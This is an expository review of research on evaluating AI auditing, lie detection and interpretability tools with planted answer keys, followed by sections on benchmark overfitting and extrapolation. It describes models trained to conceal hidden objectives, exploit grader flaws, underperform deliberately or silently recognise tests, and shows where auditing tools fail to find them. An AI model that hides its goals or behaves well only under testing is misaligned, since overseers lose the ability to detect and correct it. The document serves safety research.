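A is the probability that the probe scores a random true statement higher than a random false one. A_ceiling is this probability for a probe trained and tested on Alice's questions, and A_floor is this probability for a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers. A_ceiling averaged 0.87 and A_floor averaged 0.53. The best type of probe reached 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between them. It recovered 89% when the test did not separate easy questions from hard ones.

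| Type of probe | All models | Mistral 7B, one wording | Mistral 7B, mixed wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% | 87% | 83% |
| Difference between average true and false activations | 69% | 74% | 74% |
| CCS | 54% | 67% | −1% |
| CRC | 54% | 59% | 6% |

(A contrast pair is the same question with each of the two possible answers attached.)

The last two methods, CCS and CRC, need almost no labels. They look for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. Swapping "true" and "false" throughout doesn't change how well a direction meets this criterion. This is another symmetry, and a few labelled answers are needed to determine which end of the direction means "true". In principle, these methods could also learn from Bob's questions, for which a real user would have no labels. When Mallen and colleagues tried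 this, the share recovered fell to 15% for CCS and 36% for CRC. Both methods also failed on Mistral 7B when the questions were worded in ten or more ways, although the model answered about as well as before.

The choice of layer also mattered, because probes on middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the model's upcoming output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well on Alice's questions as the best layer's probe. Anyone can apply this rule without knowing when the model is wrong, but the evidence that it picks a good layer comes from Bob's questions and their known answers, just as the evidence for SCOT's self-tuning rule came from known pairings.

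The team also tested detectors that learned what activations looked like on Alice's easy questions and flagged anything unusual, without judging any particular answer. On average, the best detectors gave one of Bob's hard questions a higher alarm score than one of Alice's about 95% of the time. However, part of that success may come from the name alone, and a deployed model that misled its users would not have such a name in its input. For two sets of questions, about capitals and authors, the models had barely learned Bob's mistakes, so a detector of untruthful answers should have done little better than chance. The detectors still scored Bob's question higher between 69% and 90% of the time.

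The probe results are stronger evidence because they show that a model can keep a readable record of the truth while it outputs something else, which was not obvious beforehand. This held even when the model did not need the truth to make Bob's mistake. It has to compute the right sum before it can add one to the first digit, but it can apply Bob's rule about hemispheres without working out which hemisphere a city is in. The best type of probe still recovered 92% of the gap on the hemisphere task. However, the same network was also trained to answer correctly for Alice, which favoured keeping the truth available. Later researchers used models that have a secret in every conversation and have been trained not to admit it.

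### Models with something to hide

*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) used a model that gave clues to a single secret word but never said it. Methods that read the model's activations and methods that only prompted it both found the word. Later that year, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies that suited a female user but, when asked directly, denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective technique in every setting supplied the beginning of a reply and let the model continue, without looking inside the model.

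In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a different kind of test, an *auditing game*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that grade such models, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it. In another auditing game, teams that could only talk to the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed. Such games are realistic, but a team can't repeat one after learning the answer.

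*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which can start afresh each time. It used 56 versions of Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version defers to users even when they are wrong, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at the AI company Anthropic. Each behaviour appears in four versions. Two learned it from conversations that demonstrate it, and two from documents that describe a fictional AI model behaving that way. Both models in each pair were then trained not to admit the behaviour, one with a milder method and the other with a more effective one.

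The investigator, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target model and use one other tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. Each tool had 16 runs on each target model.

| Tool given to the investigator | Success over all models |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Automatically generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
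| Automatically generated prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Automatically generated beginnings for the model's own replies | 51.6% |
| Conversations recorded by Petri, an auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not examine the model's internals. How a model had learned its behaviour affected the investigator's success at least as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the milder concealment training, but in only 22.2% on models trained on demonstrations with the stronger concealment training. The tool that gave models texts to continue did best overall and reached 86.6% on the easier group. On the harder group, no tool beat plain chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points.

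Tools that read or change activations followed a similar pattern. They raised the investigator's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier group, but made the investigator slightly worse on models with the stronger concealment training. Sheshadri and colleagues had developed the tools on 12 models, all with the milder training, which may explain some of this difference. Anyone who tested the tools only on the easier group would have greatly overestimated them.

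In one case, the investigator rarely discovered the favouritism towards Anthropic staff by chatting with the model. When a tool made the model write the user's next message, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. The invented users came from the model's training conversations. If a model developed a similar bias during ordinary training, its data might contain few such conversations, so this clue might be missing.

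Some tools also produced false leads. When the investigator changed a model's activations to make it more honest, its output often included confessions to faults it did not have. The designers could recognise these confessions as false because they had planted the real behaviour. With a deployed model, an investigator might well believe them. Auditing the original Llama model would be a useful negative control, since it would show which faults the investigator reports when nobody has planted any.

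Planting does not guarantee that the answer key is right either. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that all the Llama versions showed their behaviours more strongly than the original model. They also released versions based on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 models from the collection against preregistered criteria. A model passed if it showed the behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the unmodified Qwen model. Only seven passed. If a model hardly shows a behaviour, an auditor's failure to find it is weak evidence about the auditor's ability. The paper's own method then worked on all seven. This was a cleaner test, but also more favourable to the method, because the check had removed the weakest behaviours.

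### Traces of fine-tuning

A planted behaviour may also be easier to find than a natural one for reasons unrelated to the behaviour itself. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues examined 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for experiments. They ran each model on 10,000 passages of random web text before and after fine-tuning, averaged the change in its activations over the first few words, and converted this average into the words it most resembled.

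The passages had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, but the words revealed its subject. For a model that had learned a preference for cats, they included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Between 20% and 80% of the words were relevant, depending on the kind of model. An AI investigator that had this information and could send five messages to the models identified the general subject in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for one that could send 50 messages but lacked the information. The investigator with the information came close to a full description of the fine-tuning for only 30% of the models.

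Minder and colleagues trace this to the narrowness of the training data. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can lower its training error by leaning towards cakes whatever the text. They tested this explanation by removing the constant shift from three models. All three then predicted their fine-tuning documents less well, and two predicted ordinary web text better.

They also looked for traces in models trained broadly for conversation and found few or none. The traces of narrow fine-tuning were strong enough to remain just as useful to the investigator when the comparison also included all of a model's conversational training. A method that depends on such traces could do very well on planted behaviours but find nothing in a model whose behaviour came from broad and varied training.

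One proposed remedy is to mix unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Minder and colleagues found that this removed most of the traces, but one of the three models they tested then learned the planted facts less well. This result doesn't show whether the mixing hid the facts or partly prevented the model from learning them.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *The Model Organism Lottery* by adjusting the amount of training so that all models with the same planted behaviour showed it about equally often. (A *model organism* is a model that researchers train to have a certain behaviour so that they can study it, as biologists study fruit flies.) They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts.

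Mixing then had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, mixing made the quirk clearly harder to find in two, clearly easier in two, and made no difference in the other four. The earlier result may therefore be partly due to weaker learning, though the two teams also read the activations in different ways.

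How often the oracle led to a correct identification depended heavily on the training method, even though the behaviours were equally strong. The rate was 41.1% across all the methods. It was only 10.8% for models that had acquired the quirk as part of a normal stage of their training, the closest of the seven methods to a natural origin, and 16.3% for models that had learned it from another model's answers. No ranking of the methods held for every quirk, base model and tool. Repeating the training on the same data in a different order changed little, so the differences between methods are probably not just noise.

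These were small models of about a billion parameters with harmless quirks, and larger models may behave differently. But the same tool can score very differently on two models that behave almost identically, so a score from models trained in one way reflects both the quality of the tool and the effects of that training. Szablewski and colleagues also found that the best results generally required comparing the model with a copy that lacked the quirk. Researchers always have such a copy in a fine-tuning experiment, but a deployed model may have no version that lacks only the behaviour in question.

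### When planting makes a test harder

*Pando* (2026) defends planted tests. It gives models a hidden rule for answering yes or no to a question, such as whether to buy a car, based on ten pieces of information. The rule is a decision tree, so the designers know which pieces matter for each answer. The paper admits that this sacrifices realism but argues that failures are still informative, because a method that struggles in such a simple and favourable setting is unlikely to succeed in a real audit.

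This is a good argument if a planted rule is easier to find than a natural one in every respect. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, give a reason to doubt that. Narrow training can damage a model, and they measured the damage in 80 of the *Pando* models. On a conversation test, these models reached 85.7% of the original model's score, and a classifier could easily tell their written reasoning from the original's. Wang and colleagues then replanted the same rules with a gentler training method, which repaired much of the damage.

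They ran nine tools on both sets of models. For the *logit lens*, which converts activations from the middle of a network directly into words, recovery of the rule improved most in the models whose general abilities had recovered most. They found a similar pattern in 19 models from the collection by Szablewski and colleagues, where the logit lens picked up more of a model's quirk the better the model had kept its general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). These are correlations, and the gentler training may have changed other things too. Still, damage to the models may partly explain why some tools failed, and we can't infer from such a failure how a tool would perform on an intact model.

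Planting can bias a method's score in either direction. Traces of narrow training make a behaviour easier to find, and damage to the model can make it harder. A designer can check for both by comparing the planted model with the original, which Wang and colleagues propose doing routinely. But this comparison only shows how closely the two models resemble each other, not what a model's internals would look like if the same behaviour had arisen naturally.

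### Labelling deception

The designers of all these models could say what they had planted. This is harder with deception, which safety researchers particularly want to detect. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody yet has the examples needed to test a deception detector. They focus on *strategic* deception, in which a system tries to make someone believe something false to achieve a goal. To label an example, researchers must know what the model believes and what it is trying to do, as well as whether its statement is false.

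Smith and colleagues compare several kinds of misleading behaviour. A stick insect misleads predators without trying to. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player who bluffs is acting on a guess about what the opponent will think. Smith and colleagues place a model trained to give wrong answers in response to the name "Bob" closer to the dog than to the poker player. A detector that catches these wrong answers might miss a model that lies for a purpose, and vice versa.

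Another common way to obtain examples is to put a model in a story. In one published test, the model plays a secret service agent who has been told about an incident and has to tell the president whether the documents under his guard are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and gaze, as an author would. When Smith and colleagues asked who had probably written prompts like this one, it often named an AI safety researcher. An actor who speaks false lines isn't trying to fool the audience, so it is unclear whether the model's assurance to the president should count as a lie.

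A prompt may also change what a model believes. When the team told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under most questioning. If the prompt had changed Gemini's belief, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, and a detector would be right not to flag it.

Smith and colleagues considered planting a belief by fine-tuning, so that researchers would know when the model contradicted it. But training on documents implants only some beliefs, and researchers have to question the model to find out which. If they also train the model to conceal the belief, its answers no longer show whether the planting worked. They can then look for effects on the model's behaviour, such as the replies that suited a female user, but this only works for beliefs that have such effects. Researchers can also rely on a model's written reasoning when it openly states an intention to deceive.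 This gives clear labels for current models, but only for deception that the model writes down.

A right answer may not always exist, as with the unusual carbon atoms in Arbital's entry. Smith and colleagues accept that two different sets of beliefs may predict a model's behaviour equally well, with no further fact to decide between them. They argue that nobody can currently show that a deception detector works, not that detectors will fail. A developer would want such evidence before halting a deployment because of an alarm.

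### Behaviours that nobody planted for a test

Researchers have begun to look for cases where they know the answer without having planted it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) used Chinese models that withhold information on censored subjects. The researchers could look up the facts elsewhere and check whether a technique elicited them. The withholding came from the models' development rather than a narrow experiment, so it should be free of the traces that such experiments leave. But public records don't show whether a model knows a fact, and the researchers still need evidence that it does before they can conclude that it is withholding it.

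*Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with natural ones. It therefore tests explanations of a model's behaviour by what they predict. For example, if a tool indicates that a model recommended a loan because of the applicant's job, someone can change the job, run the model again and see whether the recommendation changes. A tool is useful if an AI predictor forecasts such results better with it than without it. This method works on any model that researchers can run repeatedly, including deployed ones. It is less useful for studying a belief that a model holds but never acts on, or a plan that it would carry out only in circumstances that nobody can recreate.

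*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) adds a planted label to a natural state, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Some models remark in their written reasoning that they seem to be taking a test. A model that noticed this without mentioning it would be more worrying, because it could behave well only when it believed it was being tested. The researchers trained a model to produce a special marker instead of the remark when it recognised a test. They could then hide the marker and check whether a method could detect the recognition from the rest of the model's processing.

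The original model could already recognise tests, so the experiment avoids some of the artificiality of planted behaviours. The marker also appeared more often on most sets of prompts when the researchers told the model that they were evaluating it, so it was not just a response to the format of a question. But the original model also noticed signs of testing in the intent of a request, such as an apparent attempt to see whether it would do something harmful. The marker did not respond to these signs, only to prompts that looked like test questions. A method could therefore predict the marker perfectly and still fail to detect that a model had recognised a safety test.

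## How choosing and reusing benchmarks inflates scores

Even a benchmark with a completely correct answer key can overstate how well a method will work for its users. A score can rise without the method getting any better when designers decide which problems to include, when researchers try many versions of a method on the same problems, or when authors choose which settings and results to publish.

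### Which correspondences designers can hide

Designers can hide a correspondence only if somebody knows it, and people mostly know correspondences between things that are alike, well recorded or made from each other. English and Spanish have good dictionaries and also large Wikipedias that cover many of the same subjects. The altered yeast networks were copies of the original, the target tasks for LUMOS were transformed versions of the source tasks, and both halves of a joint assay come from the same cells. In each case, whatever gave the designers an answer key also made the matching easier. This is a *selection effect*, a difference between tested and untested cases caused by how somebody chose the tested ones.

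Suppose that a method is right on 95% of problems without symmetries and on 25% of problems with them. If nine in ten of a benchmark's problems have no symmetry, the method scores

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 25% = 88%

If only half of its users' problems have no symmetry, the method gives those users the right answer 60% of the time. This happens without any cheating or mistakes in the answer key. Adding a thousand problems to the benchmark in the same proportions would only measure the 88% more precisely.

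Reporting the two kinds of problem separately would help, because a user who expects a share s of symmetric problems could then predict an accuracy of 95% − 70% × s. But a benchmark of 100 problems would contain only ten symmetric ones, and the method's score on those ten could easily fall anywhere between 0% and 50%, so the benchmark is least precise on the problems that matter most to this user. Users can count exact symmetries, but they may be unable to measure other differences, such as how closely two collections of text resemble each other.

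Selection can also lower a score, as it did in Xu and McCord's cell-matching scenarios, but authors who want to show that a new method works have less reason to choose problems that expose failures.

### Trying many variants on the same items

Suppose researchers write 20 variants of a program that answers yes-or-no questions, and all 20 are no better than guessing. They test each variant on the same 50 questions. Luck typically moves a variant's score about 7 percentage points up or down, so the best of the 20 will score about 63% on average. On 50 new questions, that variant would average 50%. If the original test had 500 questions, the best score would average 54%, and with 10,000 it would average 51%.

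*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) distinguishes this from a more harmful practice, in which researchers see each variant's score before designing the next. The later variants then depend on the test items, and the resulting inflation is called *adaptive overfitting*. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how large it can get. In its example, a competition participant submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that scored above half, and answers each question by majority vote among them. The kept submissions are right slightly more often than chance on these particular questions, and the vote combines their small advantages. After 200 random submissions on 50 questions, the best single submission would score about 69% on average and the vote would score nearly 90%, but the participant would still get only 50% on new questions.

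The Ladder is Blum and Hardt's way of scoring a competition so that this attack gains little.

1. The organisers keep the test answers secret and choose a step size, say 5 percentage points.
2. If a submission beats the participant's best published score by more than the step, the organisers publish the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
3. Otherwise they publish the old best score again.

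With 5-point steps, a participant whose best score is 70% still sees 70% after submitting an entry that scores 73%, but sees 75% after one that scores 76%. The Ladder therefore hides the small differences that the attack relies on. The organisers can announce only about 20 improvements of this size, so participants learn little about the test items however often they submit.

With k submissions and n test items, the attack can push the error of an ordinary leaderboard to the order of √(k/n). The Ladder's error is at most of the order of (log(k)/n)^(1/3). Increasing k from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by ten and the second by only about 1.26. Blum and Hardt also used a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size to rescore 1,785 submissions to a competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests. The ranking barely changed, so honest participants would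 have lost little.

The protection weakens if one person uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The protection also weakens when a benchmark reports several measures, as most comparisons of cell-matching programs do, because a submission can then set a new record in many ways. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026), Allouah and Duchi attacked four language model benchmarks with thousands of random rules for sending each question to one of two models, then combined the rules that had done well. The combination falsely took first place in 49% of trials when the benchmark revealed only new records in a single overall score. It did so in 95% of trials when the benchmark also revealed the separate task scores of any submission that no earlier one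 had beaten on every task. These were deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary research.

### What happened to heavily reused tests

Reuse has done less harm in practice than these attacks suggest. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled pictures on which researchers had tuned image classifiers for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new test sets was 3–15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11–14 lower for ImageNet.

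Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new pictures were slightly harder. The models' ranking hardly changed between the old and new tests, and each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one. Adaptive overfitting should have removed most of the later models' apparent lead, since their designers had seen more test results. When the researchers chose only the easiest of their new ImageNet candidate images, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level.

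This result is reassuring about reusing benchmarks but worrying about choosing them, because even a careful attempt to repeat the same procedure changed the difficulty enough to lower scores by more than ten points. Moving from English–Spanish to a language with little written text is a far larger change.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about reuse in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). They examined 120 Kaggle competitions, in which participants see their scores on one part of the test data while the organisers keep another part for the final ranking. Some competitions received up to 35,000 submissions, yet any inflation was usually below one percentage point of accuracy. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, reports that its authors were deeply surprised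 by this result.

Blum and Hardt had already suggested an explanation, which is that researchers who react only to clear improvements are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a related idea with AI agents that develop machine learning models. The agents learned only whether each attempt had beaten the best so far, and they did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. The winning strategies were also simple enough that a new agent could largely reproduce the results from a description of 32 tokens (words or parts of words), which has little room for quirks of the test data. But when the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, results on those data were more than 10% better than on unseen data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

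The exceptions Roelofs and colleagues found are the cases most like hidden-correspondence benchmarks. One competition had only 90 public test items. Another had about 4,000, but they came from just seven people, so they were far from independent. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 items to protect against adaptive overfitting. The SNARE-seq benchmark has 1,047 cells, but a program that swaps two cell lines gets hundreds of them wrong at once. For this kind of error, the whole data set counts as roughly one item. Similarly, 1,500 dictionary words for English and Finnish test only once whether a method can find a map between those languages. Researchers who develop a method on three or four such data sets are much closer to the example with 50 questions than to ImageNet.

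Reusing a benchmark can also inflate scores when participants are allowed to hide their failures. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking users to choose between two anonymous replies. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test models in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. To see what a company could gain, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The gap is within the margin of error, so a company that can publish only the higher score benefits from chance. Two versions that differed scored 1,059 and 1,097. It is unclear how much 27 variants would add, because the paper describes its simulation inconsistently, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place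 and about 50 points from 20 in another.

### New items from an old recipe

Developers can tune a model to Chatbot Arena even though it receives new questions every day, because its users have typical interests and preferences that a model can learn. Singh and colleagues trained a model with different proportions of Arena data. Raising the share from 0% to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, but brought little benefit on other tasks.

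ArenaHard and the Arena belong to one *benchmark family*, a set of tests built by the same recipe, which therefore share the same regularities. A method can be overfitted to a family even if it has never seen any of the test items. The difference between a published score and accuracy in use then has two parts:

score − accuracy in use = (score − accuracy across the family) + (accuracy across the family − accuracy in use)

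Testing a method on new items from the same recipe measures only the inflation from fitting the earlier test items, and misses any inflation from fitting the recipe itself. That second kind can be large. The causal discovery program NOTEARS did well on any number of new random graphs until researchers standardised the data. This can happen without anyone looking at a test answer, because researchers who keep the ideas that do well on simulated data will tend to keep ideas that exploit the simulator.

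Recht and colleagues' new test sets have the same limit. They show that years of tuning had not fitted the models closely to particular pictures, but both versions of ImageNet used photographs from the same website and labels from the same kind of paid workers. *Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological Computational Research* recommends simulations when nobody knows the truth about real data. Simulations provide an exact answer key, but if every team uses the same simulator, their agreement about the best method may reflect only that simulator.

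### Choosing settings with the answers

Textbooks tell researchers not to choose a method's settings on the test data. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of doing so by training 36,000 models on five image, signal and text benchmarks. For each type of model, they tried 30 settings and compared the one that did best on the test data with the one that did best on a separate validation set. Choosing on the test data raised average accuracy by between 0.1 and 2.8 percentage points, usually less than the ordinary variation between runs.

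Only 2 of 40 models changed rank when every model had this advantage, but 18 moved up when each was the only one to have it. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) also reports fairly mild effects from tuning, with no sign of overtuning in about 60% of runs.

These results do not apply to methods that users will run without a known correspondence. Fregonara and colleagues compared two ways of choosing settings, both of which used correct answers. A biologist with unpaired cells has no such answers. When settings for the cell-matching programs SCOT and MMD-MA were chosen without them, the programs' scores on one data set fell by far more than 2.8 points. Rankings do not reliably carry over either, because the two programs' scores were almost equal when the answers were used but differed widely when they were not.

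### Authors who test their own methods

Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, measured how much a program's results depend on who tests it. They studied programs that clean up data from an instrument for measuring DNA methylation, and found 19 pairs in which the paper introducing the newer program had compared it with the older one. The newer program won in 18 of them (94.7%). When researchers who had developed neither program compared the same pairs, the newer one won 64.3% of the time.

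Much of the progress was real, because new programs would win only half the time if they were no better than old ones. But the survey was not systematic, and the person who collected the results knew which papers came from a program's own authors. The survey also counted wins without measuring their size, so the 30-point difference does not mean the programs were 30 points less accurate than their authors reported.

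This bias can arise without dishonesty. Buchka and colleagues point out that authors who get a poor result for their own method will look for a bug, but may accept a poor result for a rival's. Authors also know how to set up their own program better than a rival's. This familiarity could matter a good deal for a word translator or decipherment program with many settings.

Researchers also have many choices in how they design a comparison. In *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) reanalysed a comparison of 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive. They varied which data sets to include, how to measure success, how to treat failed runs and how to average the results, which gave 288 reasonable combinations. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one combination, and four more came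 second. The remaining method, which ignores all information about the individual patient, ranked third at best. For most methods, one or two changes to the original design were enough to bring them close to their best possible rank. The choice of data sets and the measure of success had the most influence, and once those were fixed, the other choices mattered much less.

A later experiment suggests that authors' choice of data sets matters outside such exercises too. Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, took two pairs of competing methods and tested each method the way its rival's authors had tested theirs. Three of the four methods did worse, mainly because the data sets were different. For one pair, both teams had used data from the same cancer archive, but one had taken 34 cancer types and the other ten,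 and they had prepared the data differently. The researchers note that authors may simply know one field better and develop their method for its data. Even then, the published results would overstate how well the method works for a user in another field.

### What each remedy leaves untouched

Sealed answers prevent authors from using the answer key to choose settings or variants, if the organisers also limit what they reveal through scores. Few fields use them. *Popularity and performance of bioinformatics software* reviewed 153 papers on tools that look for patterns in groups of genes, and only 61 of them included any validation. Tests in which one person collects the samples and another has to identify them were among the rarest kinds.

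Sealed answers can also leak. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a music task in which a language model, Kimi-K3.1-Pro, stated all four vocal ranges that a hidden test would check, although the instructions did not mention them. It also reports finding benchmark test sets in the training data of base models. A language model asked to translate a well-documented language or decipher a solved script may likewise have seen the answer in its training data. Even a perfect seal would not stop designers from choosing nine easy problems and one hard one.

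A benchmark score shows what a user without answers would get if the authors fix the whole procedure in advance, including a rule for choosing among runs that users can also follow. But authors usually choose a rule because it worked on earlier benchmarks, as SCOT's designers did, so settings fixed in advance can still be fitted to a family of benchmarks.

Neutral testers have no favourite method to protect, and Buchka and colleagues' figures suggest that this makes a real difference. But neutral testers still have to choose data sets and measures, and the comparison that produced 288 different analyses was itself meant to be neutral. If they reuse the standard tests, their results are also affected by those tests' flaws, such as translations missing from a dictionary.

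Only holding out whole families tests whether a method has overfit to a recipe. Developers might work with one simulator and test on another, or develop a translation method on Romance languages and test it on Finnish and Turkish. Testing on Portuguese after developing on Spanish would show much less. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten language model benchmarks, recommends that a test require the same kind of transfer as the eventual use, such as transfer to new tasks or later models.

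Designers also have to decide what counts as a new family. *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which concerns a tool for interpreting language models, tested on altered pairs of texts from families kept out of training. After removing duplicates, it separated 54 families that were new examples of familiar kinds of alteration from 18 whose kinds did not overlap with those of the training families. Without that separation, a reader could have taken all of them as evidence about unfamiliar kinds of alteration.

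Hidden-correspondence benchmarks rarely have as many as 18 families. If a method succeeds on all six families that its designers held out, it could still fail on up to 39% of all families, at the usual 95% confidence level. This bound assumes that the six are a random sample of the families users will meet. They can't be, because designers can hold out a family only if somebody already knows its correspondences.

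## When success on known cases supports trust in unknown ones

Suppose designers seal the answers, fix every setting in advance and report every run, and the method finds the right map in all 20 test cases. People who accept this score can still disagree about what it implies for a new case. Some treat the tests as a random sample. Others look for conditions that the tests and the new case share. A third group holds that only failures are informative, and a fourth asks how badly the method could go wrong, whatever its average score.

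### Treating the tests as a sample

If a method fails on a share p of all cases, the chance that it succeeds on all n independent, randomly drawn cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 20 cases, this chance falls below 5% once p exceeds about 14%. Twenty successes in 20 cases therefore give an upper bound of about 14% on the failure rate, with 95% confidence, just as six successes in six gave a bound of 39%.

For more than about 30 cases, 3/n approximates the bound well. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. After 100 such operations, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

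This argument is attractive because nobody has to understand why the method works. But the new case has to be drawn from the same population as the tests, and cases without a known map aren't, because of the selection effect. If half of a user's cases are of a kind that the tests never included, the method could fail on all of them. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 57% across all the user's cases, though it is still 14% for the familiar half.

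Sometimes a user can test a method on a random sample of the cases they need it for. A company that needs word maps for 200 pairs of living languages could pick 20 pairs at random, run the method, and hire bilingual speakers to check the results. Twenty successes would be good evidence about the other 180. This isn't possible for whale calls or unread scripts, because no one can check the results.

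People who apply the score to a new setting without such a sample rely on what the philosopher Daniel Steel calls *simple induction*, the assumption that a result holds in a new setting unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's *Across the Boundaries*, Trott objects that this rule is easiest to satisfy when we know least about the new setting, because we then know of no differences.

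### Looking for shared conditions

The alternative is to work out why the method succeeded and ask whether the same conditions hold in the new case. Steel's main example concerns aflatoxins, poisons that cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. Researchers can't ethically test them on people, so they compared how rats, mice and humans process them. The first stage of metabolism was similar in all three. In the second, mice broke the poison down very effectively, while rats and humans did not, which made the rat the better guide to humans. The researchers needed to know only the steps in humans where a difference was likely to matter. Steel calls this *comparative process tracing*.

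He proposed it as a way out of the *extrapolator's circle*. To know that rats are a good guide to humans, we have to know the poison works the same way in both, but if we already knew how it works in humans, we wouldn't need to study rats.

The circle is hard to escape when the unknown is a correspondence, because a biologist who doesn't know which cells match can't directly check SCOT's assumption that cells close together in one kind of measurement are also close together in the other. They can check other steps, such as whether either data set has near-symmetries and whether repeated runs reach the same best score. Process tracing therefore covers part of the chain but leaves out the assumption most likely to change with a new pair of instruments.

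Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, prefers to call the problem a *bind* because it comes in degrees. Evidence from the new setting may not settle the question but still answer so much of it that the original experiment adds little. Someone with 5,000 known word pairs can fit a map to them directly and hardly needs the record of a dictionary-free method in other languages, while someone with three pairs still depends on that record.

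Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out which shared conditions are enough to carry an experimental result from one population to another. They complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", meaning that researchers list what might go wrong but rarely say what must be true for the result to carry over.

In their first example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, then

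effect in New York = Σ (effect at age z in Los Angeles) × (share of New Yorkers aged z)

Suppose a treatment helps 10% of younger people and 40% of older people. If 70% of people in Los Angeles are younger, it helps 19% of the city's population. If only 40% of people in New York are younger, it should help 28% of the population there, assuming it works equally well for each age group in both cities. We can predict a user's accuracy from their share of symmetric problems in the same way, assuming that accuracy on each kind of problem stays the same.

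Suppose that the researchers recorded language skills instead of age, and that skills improve with age but have no influence on the treatment. New Yorkers have better skills. The Los Angeles result needs adjusting if this is because they are older, but not if they are the same age and learned earlier. The recorded data may look the same in both cases, so deciding whether to adjust requires knowing what caused the difference, which collecting more of the same data won't reveal.

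Pearl and Bareinboim express this knowledge in a *selection diagram*, a causal graph with an extra marker wherever the two populations may differ. Leaving out a marker means assuming that the mechanism is the same in both. Given the diagram, their rules determine whether the result carries over and with what adjustment. If every mechanism has a marker, the trial in Los Angeles is no help in New York.

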